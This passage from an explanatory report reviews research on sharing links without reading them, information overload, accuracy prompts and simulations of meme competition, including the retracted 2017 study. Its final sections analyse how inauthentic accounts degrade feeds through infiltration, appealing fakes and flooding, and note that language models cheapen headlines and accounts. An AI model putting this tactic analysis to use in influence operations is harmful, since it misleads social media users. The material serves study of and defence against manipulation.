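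Meta adds random noise to these totals so that nobody can work out what a particular person did. The noise can push a link's recorded number of shares below its recorded number of shares without clicks, which is impossible in reality, according to Meta's *URL Shares FAQ*. An error of 50 would make the figures useless for a link with 60 shares but would hardly matter for one with 4,000. Sundar's team therefore analysed links with more than 2,395 shares. Their results describe widely shared links, and people may behave differently with an article that a cousin sends to five relatives.

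The 75% is also a proportion of shares, not of people, so the data can't support the claim in NJIT's news release that only one in four Facebook users read the articles they share. Suppose nine users each read and share one article, and a tenth user shares 27 articles without opening any. Then 75% of the 36 shares are made without a click, although nine of the ten users read what they shared.

Some people who didn't click had nevertheless read the article. They might have read it in a newspaper's app before sharing a friend's post about it. *Characterizing the Life Cycle of Online News Stories Using Social Media Reactions* (2013), a study of Al Jazeera's audience, points out that a post can also replace a visit to the website, for example when a video plays on the social network itself. Snyder acknowledges that users may have studied some posts in ways other than clicking. The count also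 has the opposite error, because it includes users who close an article two seconds after opening it.

Meta suggests that a high number of shares without clicks might reveal an organised campaign, since people paid to spread a link have no reason to read it. Automated accounts may not open links either, but they would have to be very common to explain the result. If 5% of all shares came from automated accounts that never clicked, about 74% of everyone else's shares would still be made without clicking.

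Sundar's team concludes that people spread political content after processing headlines and descriptions only superficially. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the fact that someone didn't click a link doesn't show how carefully they read the preview. A user who shares "Harbour bridge closed until Friday" from the local newspaper has passed on the useful information and may have been right to trust it. Participants in the experiment by Sultan and colleagues also judged most headlines correctly without seeing the articles. Sharing from a preview can therefore be an informed choice if people use their judgement.

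### Links that nobody opened on Twitter

*Social Clicks* (Gabielkov, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of Twitter, reported a similar figure for a different measure. It estimated that 59% of the links people tweeted received no clicks from Twitter. The study followed links to the BBC, CNN, Fox News, *The New York Times* and *The Huffington Post* for a month in the summer of 2015, combining tweets with click counts from bit.ly, a service that shortens web addresses. The data covered 59,088 links, 2.8 million shares and 9.6 million clicks.

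The estimate depends on a correction for how the researchers sampled links. They found the links in a random 1% sample of tweets, where a link tweeted 100 times had a 63% chance of appearing (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) but a link tweeted once had only a 1% chance. They therefore gave more weight to rarely shared links. Without this weighting, the proportion of links that nobody clicked was 22%.

The 59% is the proportion of articles that got no clicks, not the proportion of people who share without reading. Most of these unclicked articles had very few shares, and together they accounted for 15% of all shares. An article with 500 shares and one click would count as clicked, even though at least 499 of those shares came without a click on Twitter.

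The Twitter data give a rough minimum for shares without clicks. Gabielkov and colleagues describe a group of links that received 40% to 50% of the shares but only about 1% of the clicks (some 96,000). Even if all those clicks came from people who shared the links, over a million shares, more than a third of the total, would have had no click from the sharer. Some of these users had presumably read the article on the news site before tweeting it. The true figure could be much higher than a third, so the Twitter results are compatible with the 75% on Facebook.

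A high share count is weak evidence that many people have read an article. The most shared 6% of links received 45% of the clicks, while a similar number of the most clicked links received about 90%.

### Whether overload causes careless sharing

These figures do not show whether information overload causes people to share links without reading them. Facebook's data include how many users saw, opened and shared each link, but not how many posts each user received. The researchers suggested that online interaction is rushed and users share spontaneously (Euronews, 2024), but they did not measure haste.

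Overload explains why users don't open a link better than it explains why they share it, since scrolling past a post takes even less effort than sharing it. In 2009 Twitter data from Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, overloaded users who received twice as many tweets forwarded only about a quarter more. These data suggest how overload could still lead to more sharing without reading. Suppose a user who receives 100 links shares four and has time to open two of those four. With 200 links, the user would share about five. If there is still time to open only two of them, the unread proportion of shared links rises from 50% to 60%. This effect is plausible but modest, and it depends on the assumption about reading time.

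The direct evidence comes from surveys. *Perceived Information Overload and Unverified Information Sharing on WeChat* (Huang, Lei and Ni, 2022) surveyed 525 people in China who used WeChat, the country's main messaging and social media app, for information about COVID-19. In December 2021, participants rated how overwhelmed they felt by this information and how often they shared it without checking it. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.28, so differences in perceived overload accounted for about 8% of the variation in reported sharing. After controlling for age, gender, education, income and exposure to COVID-19 news, each extra point on the five-point overload scale was associated with an extra 0.20 points on the five-point sharing scale. Most participants said they rarely shared unchecked information, with an average score of 1.61 on a scale where 1 meant "never".

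Huang and colleagues proposed that overload affects sharing partly through anxiety about the pandemic. In their model, anxiety accounted for 0.06 of the 0.20 points. This path mattered mainly for people who said they were more willing to share something when many others had done so. That tendency correlated with unverified sharing at 0.42, considerably more strongly than overload did.

*Examining the association between social media fatigue, cognitive ability, narcissism and misinformation* (Ahmed and Rasul, 2023) reports a larger survey, conducted in June 2022, of 8,070 people from the United States, China, Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Participants reported how mentally exhausted social media made them, then rated how accurate they thought four false claims about COVID-19 were and how likely they were to share them. One of the claims was that coconut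 relieves COVID-19 symptoms.

More fatigued people were more willing to share the claims, mainly because they were more likely to believe them. Ahmed and Rasul estimated this link through belief in seven countries, leaving out Indonesia because the vocabulary test was unreliable there. Through belief, each extra point of fatigue was associated with an increase in willingness to share that ranged from 0.037 points in the Philippines to 0.109 in Vietnam, again on a five-point scale. Apart from the link through belief, fatigue was positively associated with willingness to share only in Singapore. The link through belief was strongest among people who scored low on the vocabulary test and high on narcissism.

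This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that tired people share without thinking. If they did, more tired people should share more than less tired people who believed the claims equally. But participants had to judge each claim's accuracy, which people scrolling through a feed often don't do. And because all four claims were false, the survey can't separate discernment from response bias, a general tendency to rate claims as true or as false.

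Like Tian's survey on news avoidance, both surveys questioned people only once, so they can't establish that overload came first. Using only the WeChat correlations between overload, anxiety and sharing, the path from overload through anxiety to sharing comes to about 0.09 standard deviations. The path in which anxious people read so much about the pandemic that they feel overloaded and then share carelessly comes to about 0.08. The data fit both orders almost equally well, so placing overload first in a mediation model proves little. People who share a lot may also receive more replies and feel overloaded as a result, or heavy use of the app may cause both overload and sharing.

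Self-reports add another difficulty, since people may not notice or admit that they share without checking. Sharing without verifying also differs from sharing without reading, because someone can read an entire article and pass it on without consulting another source. A better test would randomly vary how many posts people receive and record which links they open before sharing.

### Attention to something other than accuracy

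People may share false items even when they have plenty of time, because they are thinking about something other than accuracy. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports that whether a headline was true had a large effect on how accurate people judged it to be, but little effect on their willingness to share it. Yet most participants in this line of research say it is important to share only accurate news.

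*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* sets out two possible explanations for why people share false headlines. They may know that a headline is false and share it anyway, to annoy opponents or cause trouble. Or they may care about accuracy but not consider it when sharing. A user might value accuracy more than humour, for example, but think only about whether a post will make friends laugh. Reminding these users about accuracy should change what they share, but it should make little difference to people who already know the item is false.

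Participants in these experiments saw a series of headlines in a survey, not a crowded feed, and their sharing still depended little on accuracy. A less crowded feed might therefore leave much of the problem in place. Overload could still make it worse, since a busy user may have even less attention to spare for accuracy.

Thinking about sharing may also interfere with judgement. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* cites a 2023 study by Epstein and colleagues, in which people were worse at telling true headlines from false ones when asked whether they would share them as well as whether they were accurate. This could have affected the eight-country survey, which asked both questions.

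Inattention can't explain all sharing of false claims, because some people are mistaken about what is true. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a study of Chinese readers, participants were more willing to share the false claims they had misjudged. However, they judged each claim before deciding whether to share it, which may have kept accuracy on their minds.

Social rewards also affect what people share, because users get likes for posts that please others, whether or not the posts are true. In six experiments with 951 participants, *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* tested rewards and punishments that depended on whether a post was true. With these incentives, participants shared a higher proportion of true information relative to false, so people can evidently be more selective when they have a reason to be.

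### Accuracy prompts and read-first prompts

An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether a post is true before sharing it, without telling them which posts are false. In the most common version, people first rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline. Other versions show a short video, offer tips for spotting false news or mention that most people think accuracy is important.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined all 20 experiments their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Eleven were unpublished, so the analysis avoids the usual bias towards successful results. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share false headlines fell from 0.341 without an accuracy prompt to 0.309 with one. For true headlines it rose from 0.396 to 0.404, a difference that could be due to chance.

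The researchers describe this as a 10% reduction in intentions to share false headlines and a 72% increase in sharing discernment, the gap between intentions to share true and false headlines. The second percentage is large because the gap was small to begin with. If the scores were probabilities and 5% of a feed were false, false headlines would fall from 4.3% to 3.9% of what people shared. Prompts would help a little, at very low cost, but people would still share false headlines almost as readily as true ones.

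In an early study, *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, rating a single headline nearly tripled sharing discernment, but the average increase across the 14 experiments that used this type of prompt was 60%. Combining it with other prompts, or asking people to rate ten headlines, seemed to work about twice as well, although different experiments tested the different versions. The effect persisted in more representative samples, but it was smaller than among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

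Other research groups have replicated the effect in preregistered experiments but have asked whether it fades quickly. Pennycook and Rand found no significant decline over successive headlines within a session, which does not show what happens after a week of daily reminders. Most of the evidence concerns what people say they would share. The main exception is a large Twitter experiment in which Pennycook and colleagues sent prompts to users who had been sharing low-quality news and found that the quality of the news they shared improved.

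A read-first prompt encourages people to open a link before sharing it. Sundar has suggested that platforms require users to confirm that they have read the full content, but his study did not test this. Twitter introduced a gentler version in 2020 and said that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing it. That increase still leaves many articles unopened, and the figure doesn't measure whether users shared fewer falsehoods. Reading an article helps if it corrects an exaggerated headline, but may do harm if the article is a well-written fabrication that makes a doubtful headline seem credible.

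Both kinds of prompt depend on the user's judgement. An accuracy prompt may stop someone from sharing a headline that looks absurd on reflection, but it should do little against a fake that still looks plausible after a second look. As generated images and video become harder to recognise, prompts will probably work less well on them than on the headlines in these experiments.

### Headlines, long articles and videos

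If most people share from the preview, a manipulator needs only a headline, a picture and a short description. Facebook takes the headline and description from text that the page's author supplies, usually in the page's code, so they need not match the article.

This limits how much cheap long articles can add to sharing. Let *u* be the proportion of shares that people make without clicking, and suppose a better article multiplies the remaining shares by *k*. The total then changes by a factor of

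*u* + (1 − *u*)*k*

If 75% of shares come from people who haven't opened the link (*u* = 0.75), improving the article enough to double sharing among people who open it raises total shares by only 25%. Improving the preview enough to double sharing among people who don't open the link raises the total by 75%, and may also persuade more people to open it.

Headlines were already easy to write before language models, since a person can invent a dozen in an hour. A model can write thousands, which lets a manipulator try many claims and wordings and keep those that people share. This doesn't require long articles, though generated articles may still help make a new website look like an established newspaper or convince the minority who do click.

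Unlike posts that link to articles, images and short videos usually have nothing to open. Everyone who watches a 15-second clip to the end before sharing it has seen the whole message, so a more convincing fake can influence all of those shares, not just the quarter that follow a click. Generative models therefore probably affect the sharing of images and videos more than the sharing of articles. The Facebook dataset covers only links, so it doesn't measure how carefully people look at images and videos.

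## How limited attention affects which messages spread

Most messages on social media get few shares or none, and a handful get millions. Simulations of social networks show that competition for attention can produce differences this extreme even when no message is funnier, more shocking or more useful than the rest.

### Virality without quality

Weng, Flammini and colleagues (2012), in *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*, simulated a network of users who share memes, which are any pieces of information that people pass on, such as links, phrases or pictures. Each user had a list of recent posts, shared memes with their neighbours in the network and developed interests over time. Posts dropped off the list after a period that the researchers could shorten or lengthen to make attention scarcer or more plentiful. They gave no meme any built-in appeal.

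*Whether tweets live or die depends more on network, competition for attention* (2012), a news release from Indiana University, describes a simulation in which a few memes became hugely popular while most disappeared, as they do on Twitter. Early luck can produce this pattern. If two well-connected users share a meme soon after it appears, thousands of others get a chance to share it too, while an identical meme drops off everyone's list. The team compared the simulation with data covering 120 million retweets, 12.5 million users and 1.3 million hashtags. The simulation stopped matching the data when the team left out either the network or the limit on attention.

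*Competition-induced criticality in a model of meme popularity* (Gleeson, Ward and O'Sullivan, 2013) analyses a mathematical model in which a new tweet overwrites what was on followers' screens, so one meme can gain a place only if another loses one. When new memes are rare, each share therefore leads to about one further share on average. This puts memes on the borderline between dying out and growing, where a meme may get three shares or 30,000 by chance. In models of this kind, memes with at least 1,000 shares are about a third as common as memes with at least 100.

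These results show that differences in quality aren't necessary to explain why popularity is so uneven. Quality may still have an effect, and The Journalist's Resource points out that Weng and colleagues never claimed it had none.

### A model in which users prefer quality

Qiu, Oliveira and colleagues (2017), in *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, asked what happens when users do prefer better memes. Their simulation repeats four steps:

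1. The program picks a user at random.
2. With probability μ, the information load, the user posts a new meme. The program gives it a quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. Otherwise, the user reshares one of the last α posts in their feed, where α is the attention depth.
4. The post goes to the top of the feeds of all the user's neighbours. Any feed that now has more than α posts loses its oldest one.

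In the third step, the chance that the user picks a particular post *m* is

*P*(*m*) = *f*(*m*) / Σ*f*(*j*)

where *f* is a post's quality and the sum covers all α posts in the feed. A post of quality 0.8 is always four times as likely to win as a post of quality 0.2 beside it. Quality can mean anything that makes people more likely to share a post, such as originality, beauty or truth.

Most of the simulations used 1,000 users with an average of 20 connections each. Qiu and colleagues let the network settle, followed 100,000 new memes until they had disappeared from every feed, and repeated this 20 times. They calculated the discriminative power, τ, which measures how closely the ranking of memes by popularity matches their ranking by quality. If we ignore ties, τ is the fraction of pairs in which the better meme got more shares, minus the fraction in which it got fewer. It is 1 when the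 rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

### Ten posts in a feed

Suppose a user's feed has ten posts, each with a quality of either 0.8 (good) or 0.2 (poor), and the user reshares one with a probability proportional to its quality. If there are five of each, the good posts have a total quality of 4 and the poor ones a total of 1, so the user reshares a good post 80% of the time. If two are good and eight are poor, both groups have a total of 1.6, and the chance of resharing a good post falls to 50%. With one good post and nine poor ones, the chance is 0.8 out of 2.6, or 31%.

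The user's preference is the same in all three feeds. The user chooses poor posts more often because there are more of them, just as the even-handed reader of headlines ended up with more false beliefs in a feed with more false items. A sender who can produce poor posts cheaply could make them a larger share of the feed.

Qiu and colleagues found an overload effect even though the average quality of new posts in their model is always 0.5, however many there are. A higher load does harm because it leaves fewer rounds of selection. Each time users choose what to reshare, good posts become more common, so the next users choose from a better feed. New posts interrupt this process by pushing out posts that have already survived some selection.

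The fraction of posts that are new, μ, determines the number of rounds. The remaining posts are reshares, so the average meme gets (1 − μ)/μ reshares, or 4 when μ is 0.2 and one third when μ is 0.75.

An equation from Notarmuzi and Castellano (2018), in *Analytical study of quality-biased competition dynamics for memes in social media*, shows how much this matters. It gives the approximate number of memes of each quality in circulation once the network has settled down. If half of all new posts have a quality of 0.8 and half have a quality of 0.2, the proportion of good posts in people's feeds, *g*, satisfies

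*g* = μ/2 + (1 − μ) × 0.8*g* / (0.8*g* + 0.2(1 − *g*))

New posts contribute μ/2 and reshares contribute the rest. Solving the equation for different loads gives these results:

| Information load (μ) | Reshares per good post | Reshares per poor post | Good posts in feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.7 | 0.28 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 53% |

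At a load (μ) of 0.2, a good post gets 27 times as many reshares as a poor one. The ratio falls to about six at 0.75 and to four, the good post's advantage in a single choice, as μ approaches 1. Filippo Menczer, who led the project, made the same point about the full model in an interview with Akpan (2017), in *Study retracted*. He said people don't lose their ability to recognise quality, but "the system as a whole is incapable of making that discrimination."

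### Attention depth and diversity

Qiu and colleagues also found that τ falls when users consider fewer posts. If half the posts in circulation are good, a user who looks at two has a 25% chance of seeing no good posts, while a user who looks at ten has a 0.1% chance. Notarmuzi and Castellano found that α had only a very weak effect on how long memes last and how popular they become. Both findings may be right, since a short feed can make each meme's fate depend more on luck without changing the averages much.

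A low load also has a drawback. If nobody posts anything new, a single meme eventually takes over every feed, and it isn't always one of the best. Qiu and colleagues therefore also measured diversity, using entropy, which is high when many memes have similar shares of people's feeds and zero when one meme fills them all. As the load rose, diversity increased and discriminative power fell. But when users looked at many posts, the network could sustain a wide range of memes with little loss of discriminative power. In the model, then, good posts can be helped by users looking at more posts as well as by reducing the number of new ones.

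### Calibration with data from Twitter and Tumblr

Qiu and colleagues estimated μ from a million Twitter users in a 2014 sample of tweets. They divided each user's number of original tweets by their total number of tweets and retweets, and the average was about 0.75. They estimated α from about ten million scrolling sessions on the mobile app of Tumblr, a blogging platform, over two weeks in 2016. They counted how often a person scrolled at least 500 pixels and then stopped for at least a second, which happened about 14 times in an average session.

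When every simulated user had these average values, τ was roughly 70% of the highest level the model could reach. When users instead had different values drawn from the data, τ fell to about 0.17. If there were no ties, the better of two memes would then be the more popular one in 58.5% of pairs, compared with 50% if quality had no effect. Variation among users lowers τ because those who look at very few posts reduce it a lot, while those who look at hundreds raise it only slightly.

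The Twitter data may exaggerate this variation. The sample contained only about a tenth of public tweets, so the researchers could have seen just a few posts from many users. If half of someone's posts are retweets and the sample includes three of that person's posts, there is a one-in-four chance that either all three or none are retweets, which would put μ at 0 or 1 instead of 0.5. Such errors should roughly cancel out in the average, but they increase the variation in μ, and that variation lowered τ to 0.17.

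The calibration is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. With the same μ for everyone, the model reproduced the popularity of real hashtags only when μ was below about 0.2, and at high loads no meme went viral. Yet the measured average is 0.75, and some memes on Twitter do go viral. Letting μ vary between users may help, since some users mostly reshare, but the average load alone describes the network poorly.

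Notarmuzi and Castellano also note that the most popular memes last the longest in the model, but researchers have not found this strong link in Twitter data. They consider it another weakness that the shape of the network hardly affects the results, which is surprising given how much it mattered in Weng and colleagues' work. Overall, they call the model a "gross oversimplification" of how memes spread. It is better suited to showing that a mechanism can work than to estimating how strong it is on a particular platform.

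### The 2019 retraction

The most widely reported claim in Qiu and colleagues' paper was that low-quality information is as likely to go viral as high-quality information. The claim came from a chart of how many shares memes received in the model, with the top two thirds counted as high-quality and the rest as low-quality. The two groups appeared to spread about equally well.

That chart was wrong. Lee reports in *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted* that a team member discovered errors in the spring of 2018 and that the researchers themselves asked for the retraction. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper on 7 January 2019. The team blamed a software bug and a discrepancy in its modelling. In the corrected chart, the popularity of high-quality memes has a much broader distribution, while low-quality memes "do not become popular", according to the retraction notice quoted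 by IFLScience. The corrected model therefore did not reproduce the equal virality of true and false news.

According to the notice, the paper's other results remain valid. Within the model, τ still falls as the load rises and as attention depth shrinks. The figure of 0.17 is somewhat uncertain because one of the errors was a bug, but the direction of the effects doesn't depend on it. In Notarmuzi and Castellano's independent analysis, quality also makes less difference at higher loads.

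An editor's note added to Akpan's article in 2019 summarises the findings that still stand as "The more you're overwhelmed, the more likely you are to share low-quality information". This is true of the study's simulated users, because a higher load leaves them with worse feeds to choose from. The study did not measure how the quality of what real people share changes with load.

The paper also included real data from Emergent, a project that tracked rumours and recorded how often Facebook users shared 1,125 articles in 2014 and 2015. The 383 articles that supported false claims or undermined true ones were about as likely to go viral as the 742 that supported true claims or debunked false ones. Before the retraction, this seemed to confirm the model. But the corrected model predicts an advantage for quality, so something else seems to help false stories spread on Facebook. Menczer told Lee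 that limited attention by itself "does not seem sufficient to explain the virality of misinformation", and his group went on to study other factors, including inauthentic accounts.

The Facebook comparison probably omits thousands of false stories that nobody noticed, because Emergent's reporters chose claims that were already in the news. Including them could make false stories look much less successful.

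### Quality is not the same as truth

Even a flawless version of the model would explain the spread of false news only if people were less likely to share false posts. In experiments by Pennycook and colleagues, a headline's truth had little effect on whether people wanted to share it. The model predicts that a false headline and a true one with the same *f* will be equally popular at any load.

If false stories are more attractive because they are surprising or flattering, they have a higher *f*. Repeated selection then favours them, and a higher load would reduce their advantage. A fall in τ is therefore harmful only to the extent that people prefer to share what is true. *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto published in October, still describes linking attention to information quality as the field's next step.

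### Visibility and divided attention on Twitter

Observational studies have tested the assumption that attention is limited. For *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion*, Hodas and Lerman (2012) collected three weeks of tweets from the autumn of 2010. They excluded links that spread through spam or automated campaigns and analysed the remaining 2,072, which about 487,000 users had retweeted.

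The chance that a user retweeted a link after seeing it arrive once depended on *n*, the number of accounts the user followed:

chance = 0.22*n*^0.21 / (*n* + 0.53)

This gives a chance of 3.4% for someone who follows ten accounts and 0.6% for someone who follows 100. These links were unusually successful, so the chance for an ordinary link was probably lower. The comparison also involves different people, but the gap doesn't seem to arise because those who follow many accounts are less interested. When Hodas and Lerman adjusted for the share of a user's feed that a link made up, people who followed many accounts responded in much the same way as people who followed few. Seeing a link ten times among tweets from 200 accounts had about the same effect as seeing it once among tweets from 20.

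Links also lost visibility quickly. Retweets were most common about two minutes after a link arrived, then declined as newer tweets pushed it down the feed. People who followed many accounts retweeted sooner, presumably because a link they missed at first soon became hard to find.

The links themselves didn't seem to become less interesting with age. A user who received a link ten days after it first appeared on Twitter was about as likely to retweet it as a user who received it on the first day. Hodas and Lerman give an example of old information becoming visible again. In 2008, Google News mistakenly featured a 2002 story about United Airlines filing for bankruptcy protection, and the company's share price plummeted.

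They also estimated how interesting each link was from how often people retweeted it after a single exposure. More interesting links reached somewhat more people, but links of similar interest could differ in reach by a factor of 100,000. This is probably the best real evidence that appeal and popularity are only loosely related, though it doesn't cover accuracy. Some of the variation must also come from who posted a link first, since celebrities have far more followers than most people.

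A platform's design can change how visible a post is. On Digg, new recommendations from friends did not move a story back up the queue, so it had often sunk out of sight by the time several friends had recommended it. On Twitter, each new retweet moved a link back to the top. Ranked feeds give platforms even more control, because a post's place no longer depends mainly on when it arrived.

### How overload slows each message

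In the 2009 Twitter data from Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, the 10% of active users who received more than about 30 tweets an hour, the threshold for overload, produced 45% of all retweets. Tweets below the 100th position in a feed were less than a tenth as likely to be retweeted as those in the top ten.

Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues also tracked the spread of 2,413 hashtags. Among users who had seen the same number of people they followed use a hashtag, those who received many tweets were far less likely to adopt it. The highest adoption rate among users who received fewer tweets was about ten times the highest rate among those who received many. The researchers saw similar differences for a way of marking retweets and for a link-shortening service.

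A modest fall in the chance of sharing can greatly reduce how far a message travels. Suppose each person who shares a post has 100 followers, and 0.8% of them share it. Each share leads to 0.8 more on average, so the post gets a total of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or five shares. If the followers are already overloaded and their inflow doubles, the chance of sharing falls to 0.51%, based on the exponent of −0.65 that Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues estimated. Each share now leads to 0.51 more, and the total is about two. If each share had initially led to 1.2 more, the post could have spread through the whole network. The same proportional fall reduces that figure to 0.76, and the post dies out after about four shares on average.

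Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues found similar results when they simulated 50,000 chains of sharing on an artificial network of 1,024 users. More than 12% of the chains reached at least three people when there was little other traffic, but only 0.1% did when there was 100 times as much. Under heavy traffic, most chains also ended sooner, but a few lasted much longer, because overloaded users sometimes find old tweets by searching or visiting someone's profile. A debunked rumour could come back this way weeks later.

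*The Simple Rules of Social Contagion* (2013) reports that highly connected people amplify the spread of a disease but inhibit the spread of information. *The Effects of Information Overload on Online Conversation Dynamics* (2019) reports that overloaded users received larger and more viral cascades but couldn't take part in them at the same rate.

Overload slows the spread of manipulated messages along with all others. Whether it reduces the total spread of false posts depends on what causes the overload. Suppose an overloaded user receives 100 posts, five of them false, and is equally likely to share any of them. If another 100 true posts arrive, the user becomes 36% less likely to share each post, so the expected number of false posts shared also falls by 36%. If the extra 100 posts are all false, each post is still 36% less likely to be shared, but there are now 105 false posts instead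 of five. The user is expected to share about 13 times as many false posts as before and 36% fewer true ones. A manipulator who posts in volume can therefore gain overall even though each message is less likely to be shared.

### Faster turnover

More competition also shortens how long any subject holds people's attention. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* reports that topics still reach about the same peak of popularity as in earlier years, but now rise and fall faster. *Competition Dynamics in the Meme Ecosystem* (2021) similarly finds that memes have become shorter-lived as people have created more of them, and suggests that the collective attention span on social media is decreasing.

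Topics can fade faster even if individual attention spans haven't changed. If total attention is fixed and every topic reaches the same peak, twice as many topics can fit only if each lasts about half as long. A correction may then arrive after people have moved on from the false story, even if fact-checkers work as fast as before.

### Concentrated and scattered attention

The models by Weng and Qiu limit how much users can attend to, while Kainz and colleagues examined how people divide their attention. They simulated 50 agents who gossip about one another's honesty and update their opinions with each message. One agent always lies and tries to convince everyone that it is honest. Each lie by any agent has a 10% chance of giving that agent away, much as a blush might.

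In one version, agents prefer to talk about those they know or have heard a lot about. An agent who is twice as familiar is about nine times as likely to be the topic. This helps the liar, because every message about it makes it more familiar and so more likely to be discussed again. Under these conditions, its propaganda succeeded, and opinions became volatile and polarised. When agents chose topics at random instead, the liar's influence collapsed in every type of network tested, and opinions broadly matched reality.

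Kainz and colleagues conclude that people could resist manipulation by following a wider range of topics, which takes less effort than checking each claim. In a real feed, though, new topics bring new posts to judge and unfamiliar sources. The researchers have not yet tested whether people could follow this advice, and their simulated agents can talk only about each other's honesty, while social media users choose among unrelated subjects such as football, a war and a friend's holiday. Still, the simulation suggests that a manipulator gains more from being talked about constantly than from any single convincing message.

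## What deliberate flooding by inauthentic accounts does to a network

Someone who wants to manipulate a social network can run hundreds of accounts, win followers for them and share the same posts repeatedly to make those posts look popular. Researchers struggle to measure how much each tactic contributes because platforms give them little data and they can't ethically run a deceptive campaign on real users. Menczer's group at Indiana University has therefore studied these tactics in a simulation.

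### The SimSoM model

*Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes SimSoM, a model that gives each post separate scores for quality and appeal. Quality covers properties such as accuracy and originality, while appeal affects how often people share the post. A false post can therefore be more appealing than a true one, whereas in the group's 2017 model, the subject of the retracted paper, better posts were always more appealing.

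At each step, the program picks a user. Half the time the user posts something new, and otherwise the user reshares one of the 15 posts in their feed. The chance of picking a particular post *m* is

*P*(*m*) = *a*·*e*·*r* / Σ(*a*·*e*·*r*)

where *a* is the post's appeal, *e* is its engagement (how many times the accounts the user follows have shared it) and *r* is its recency, which falls the longer the post has been in the feed. The sum covers all 15 posts. If two posts are equally recent, but one has twice the appeal and twice as many shares, the user is four times as likely to pick it.

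Posts by real users usually have high quality (about 0.9 on average) and low appeal (about 0.17). Inauthentic accounts post only messages with a quality of 0. They can use three tactics:

- Infiltration (γ) is the probability that any given real user follows any given inauthentic account.
- Deception (φ) is the probability that an inauthentic account's message has the maximum appeal of 1. Its other messages are no more appealing than those of real users.
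- Flooding (θ) is the number of times an inauthentic account shares the same message, which inflates the message's engagement.

The simulated network is based on 10,006 Twitter accounts from June 2017, each following about 180 others. The team chose accounts that had shared at least ten links to news sources, including at least one low-quality source, so these users were probably more exposed to misinformation than most. The team then added about 500 inauthentic accounts, or one for every 20 real ones.

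The table shows the average quality of the posts in real users' feeds, as a percentage of the level without inauthentic accounts.

| Infiltration (γ) | Flooding (θ) | Deception (φ) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 | Under 50% |
| 1% | 64 | 0 | Under 70% |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | About 70% |
| 1% | 64 | 1 | Under 70% |
| 10% | 64 | 0 | 40% |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 10% | 64 | 1 | 30% |

The team's December 2023 preprint gives the same percentages for a maximum θ of 32, but the published paper uses 64.

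These percentages also show roughly how much of each feed comes from real users. Inauthentic messages have a quality of 0, and the average quality of real users' posts hardly changes because, in the model, quality doesn't affect how often people share those posts. With 10% infiltration, inauthentic accounts therefore produce more than half of the messages in feeds, although they make up 5% of all accounts. If every account posts equally often, each inauthentic message gets at least 20 times as many views as a real user's post.

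### Why followers matter more than volume

With 500 inauthentic accounts and an infiltration level of 10%, the average user follows 50 inauthentic accounts and 180 real ones, so more than a fifth of the accounts they follow are fake. Each fake account has about 1,000 real followers. At 1% infiltration, the average user follows five fake accounts.

Each new follower gives an inauthentic account access to another feed and, if the follower reshares the message, to that person's followers too. Flooding mostly affects feeds the account already reaches. Each feed lists a message only once, so sharing it 64 times doesn't fill 64 places. Repeated sharing does make the user more likely to pick the message, but each additional share adds less.

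Suppose a feed has 15 equally appealing and equally recent posts. One is inauthentic, and each of the others has been shared once. Without flooding, a user who reshares a post has a 7% chance of picking the inauthentic one. The chance rises to 36% if the inauthentic account shares its post eight times and to 82% if it shares it 64 times. Doubling the shares to 128 adds only eight percentage points. Deception, which makes a message more appealing, can raise the chance to at most 30% when the other posts have average appeal.

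The simulations don't show which tactic is most cost-effective for a manipulator. The team increased infiltration tenfold and flooding 64-fold, but gaining ten times as many followers could cost far more than posting 64 times as often. Language models make posts cheaper to write, but they don't automatically bring followers.

Generative AI tools could increase infiltration by making it cheaper to run more accounts. Truong and colleagues note that in their model, adding inauthentic accounts has the same effect on quality as increasing infiltration. By that reasoning, 5,000 accounts with 100 followers each would do about as much damage as 500 accounts with 1,000 followers each. An operator could therefore reach more people without making any single account popular, provided each new account attracts some real followers.

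SimSoM's main limitation is that its users see only what the accounts they follow have shared, while many platforms now recommend posts from other accounts too. On such a platform, a manipulator may need few followers, so appeal and inflated engagement could matter more than in SimSoM. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations could change the effects of the tactics.

### Why targeting influential users does less harm

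In SimSoM, manipulators did more damage when they gained followers at random than when they targeted people with large audiences, people who often shared misinformation, or people on one side of politics.

Inauthentic accounts had the same average number of followers under every strategy, so targeting influential users filled those users' feeds with inauthentic messages that competed with one another. A person with ten such messages in their feed can reshare only one at a time, and newer posts may push out the rest, whereas ten people with one message each could reshare them all at once. Influential users' larger audiences didn't make up for this crowding, and most other users saw fewer inauthentic messages.

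Crowding also explains why networks with very popular accounts were more vulnerable when inauthentic accounts gained followers at random. In the Twitter data, people with many followers usually followed many accounts too. Good posts piled up in their feeds and displaced one another, while inauthentic messages were spread more evenly. Rewiring the network so that no account was very popular raised average quality.

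The result concerns average quality across the whole network, but the targeted users were worse off. A campaign that wants to influence one party's supporters, or journalists, could still benefit from targeting them. A small operation that can win only 20 followers might also do best with influential ones. Truong and colleagues leave attackers with limited resources to future research.

### A liar that everyone talks about

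Reaching a broad audience also helped the liar in the simulation by Kainz and colleagues. The liar praised itself in messages to several agents at once, preferring agents with good reputations. In private, it flattered agents it considered dishonest, who then formed a better opinion of it and helped spread its praise.

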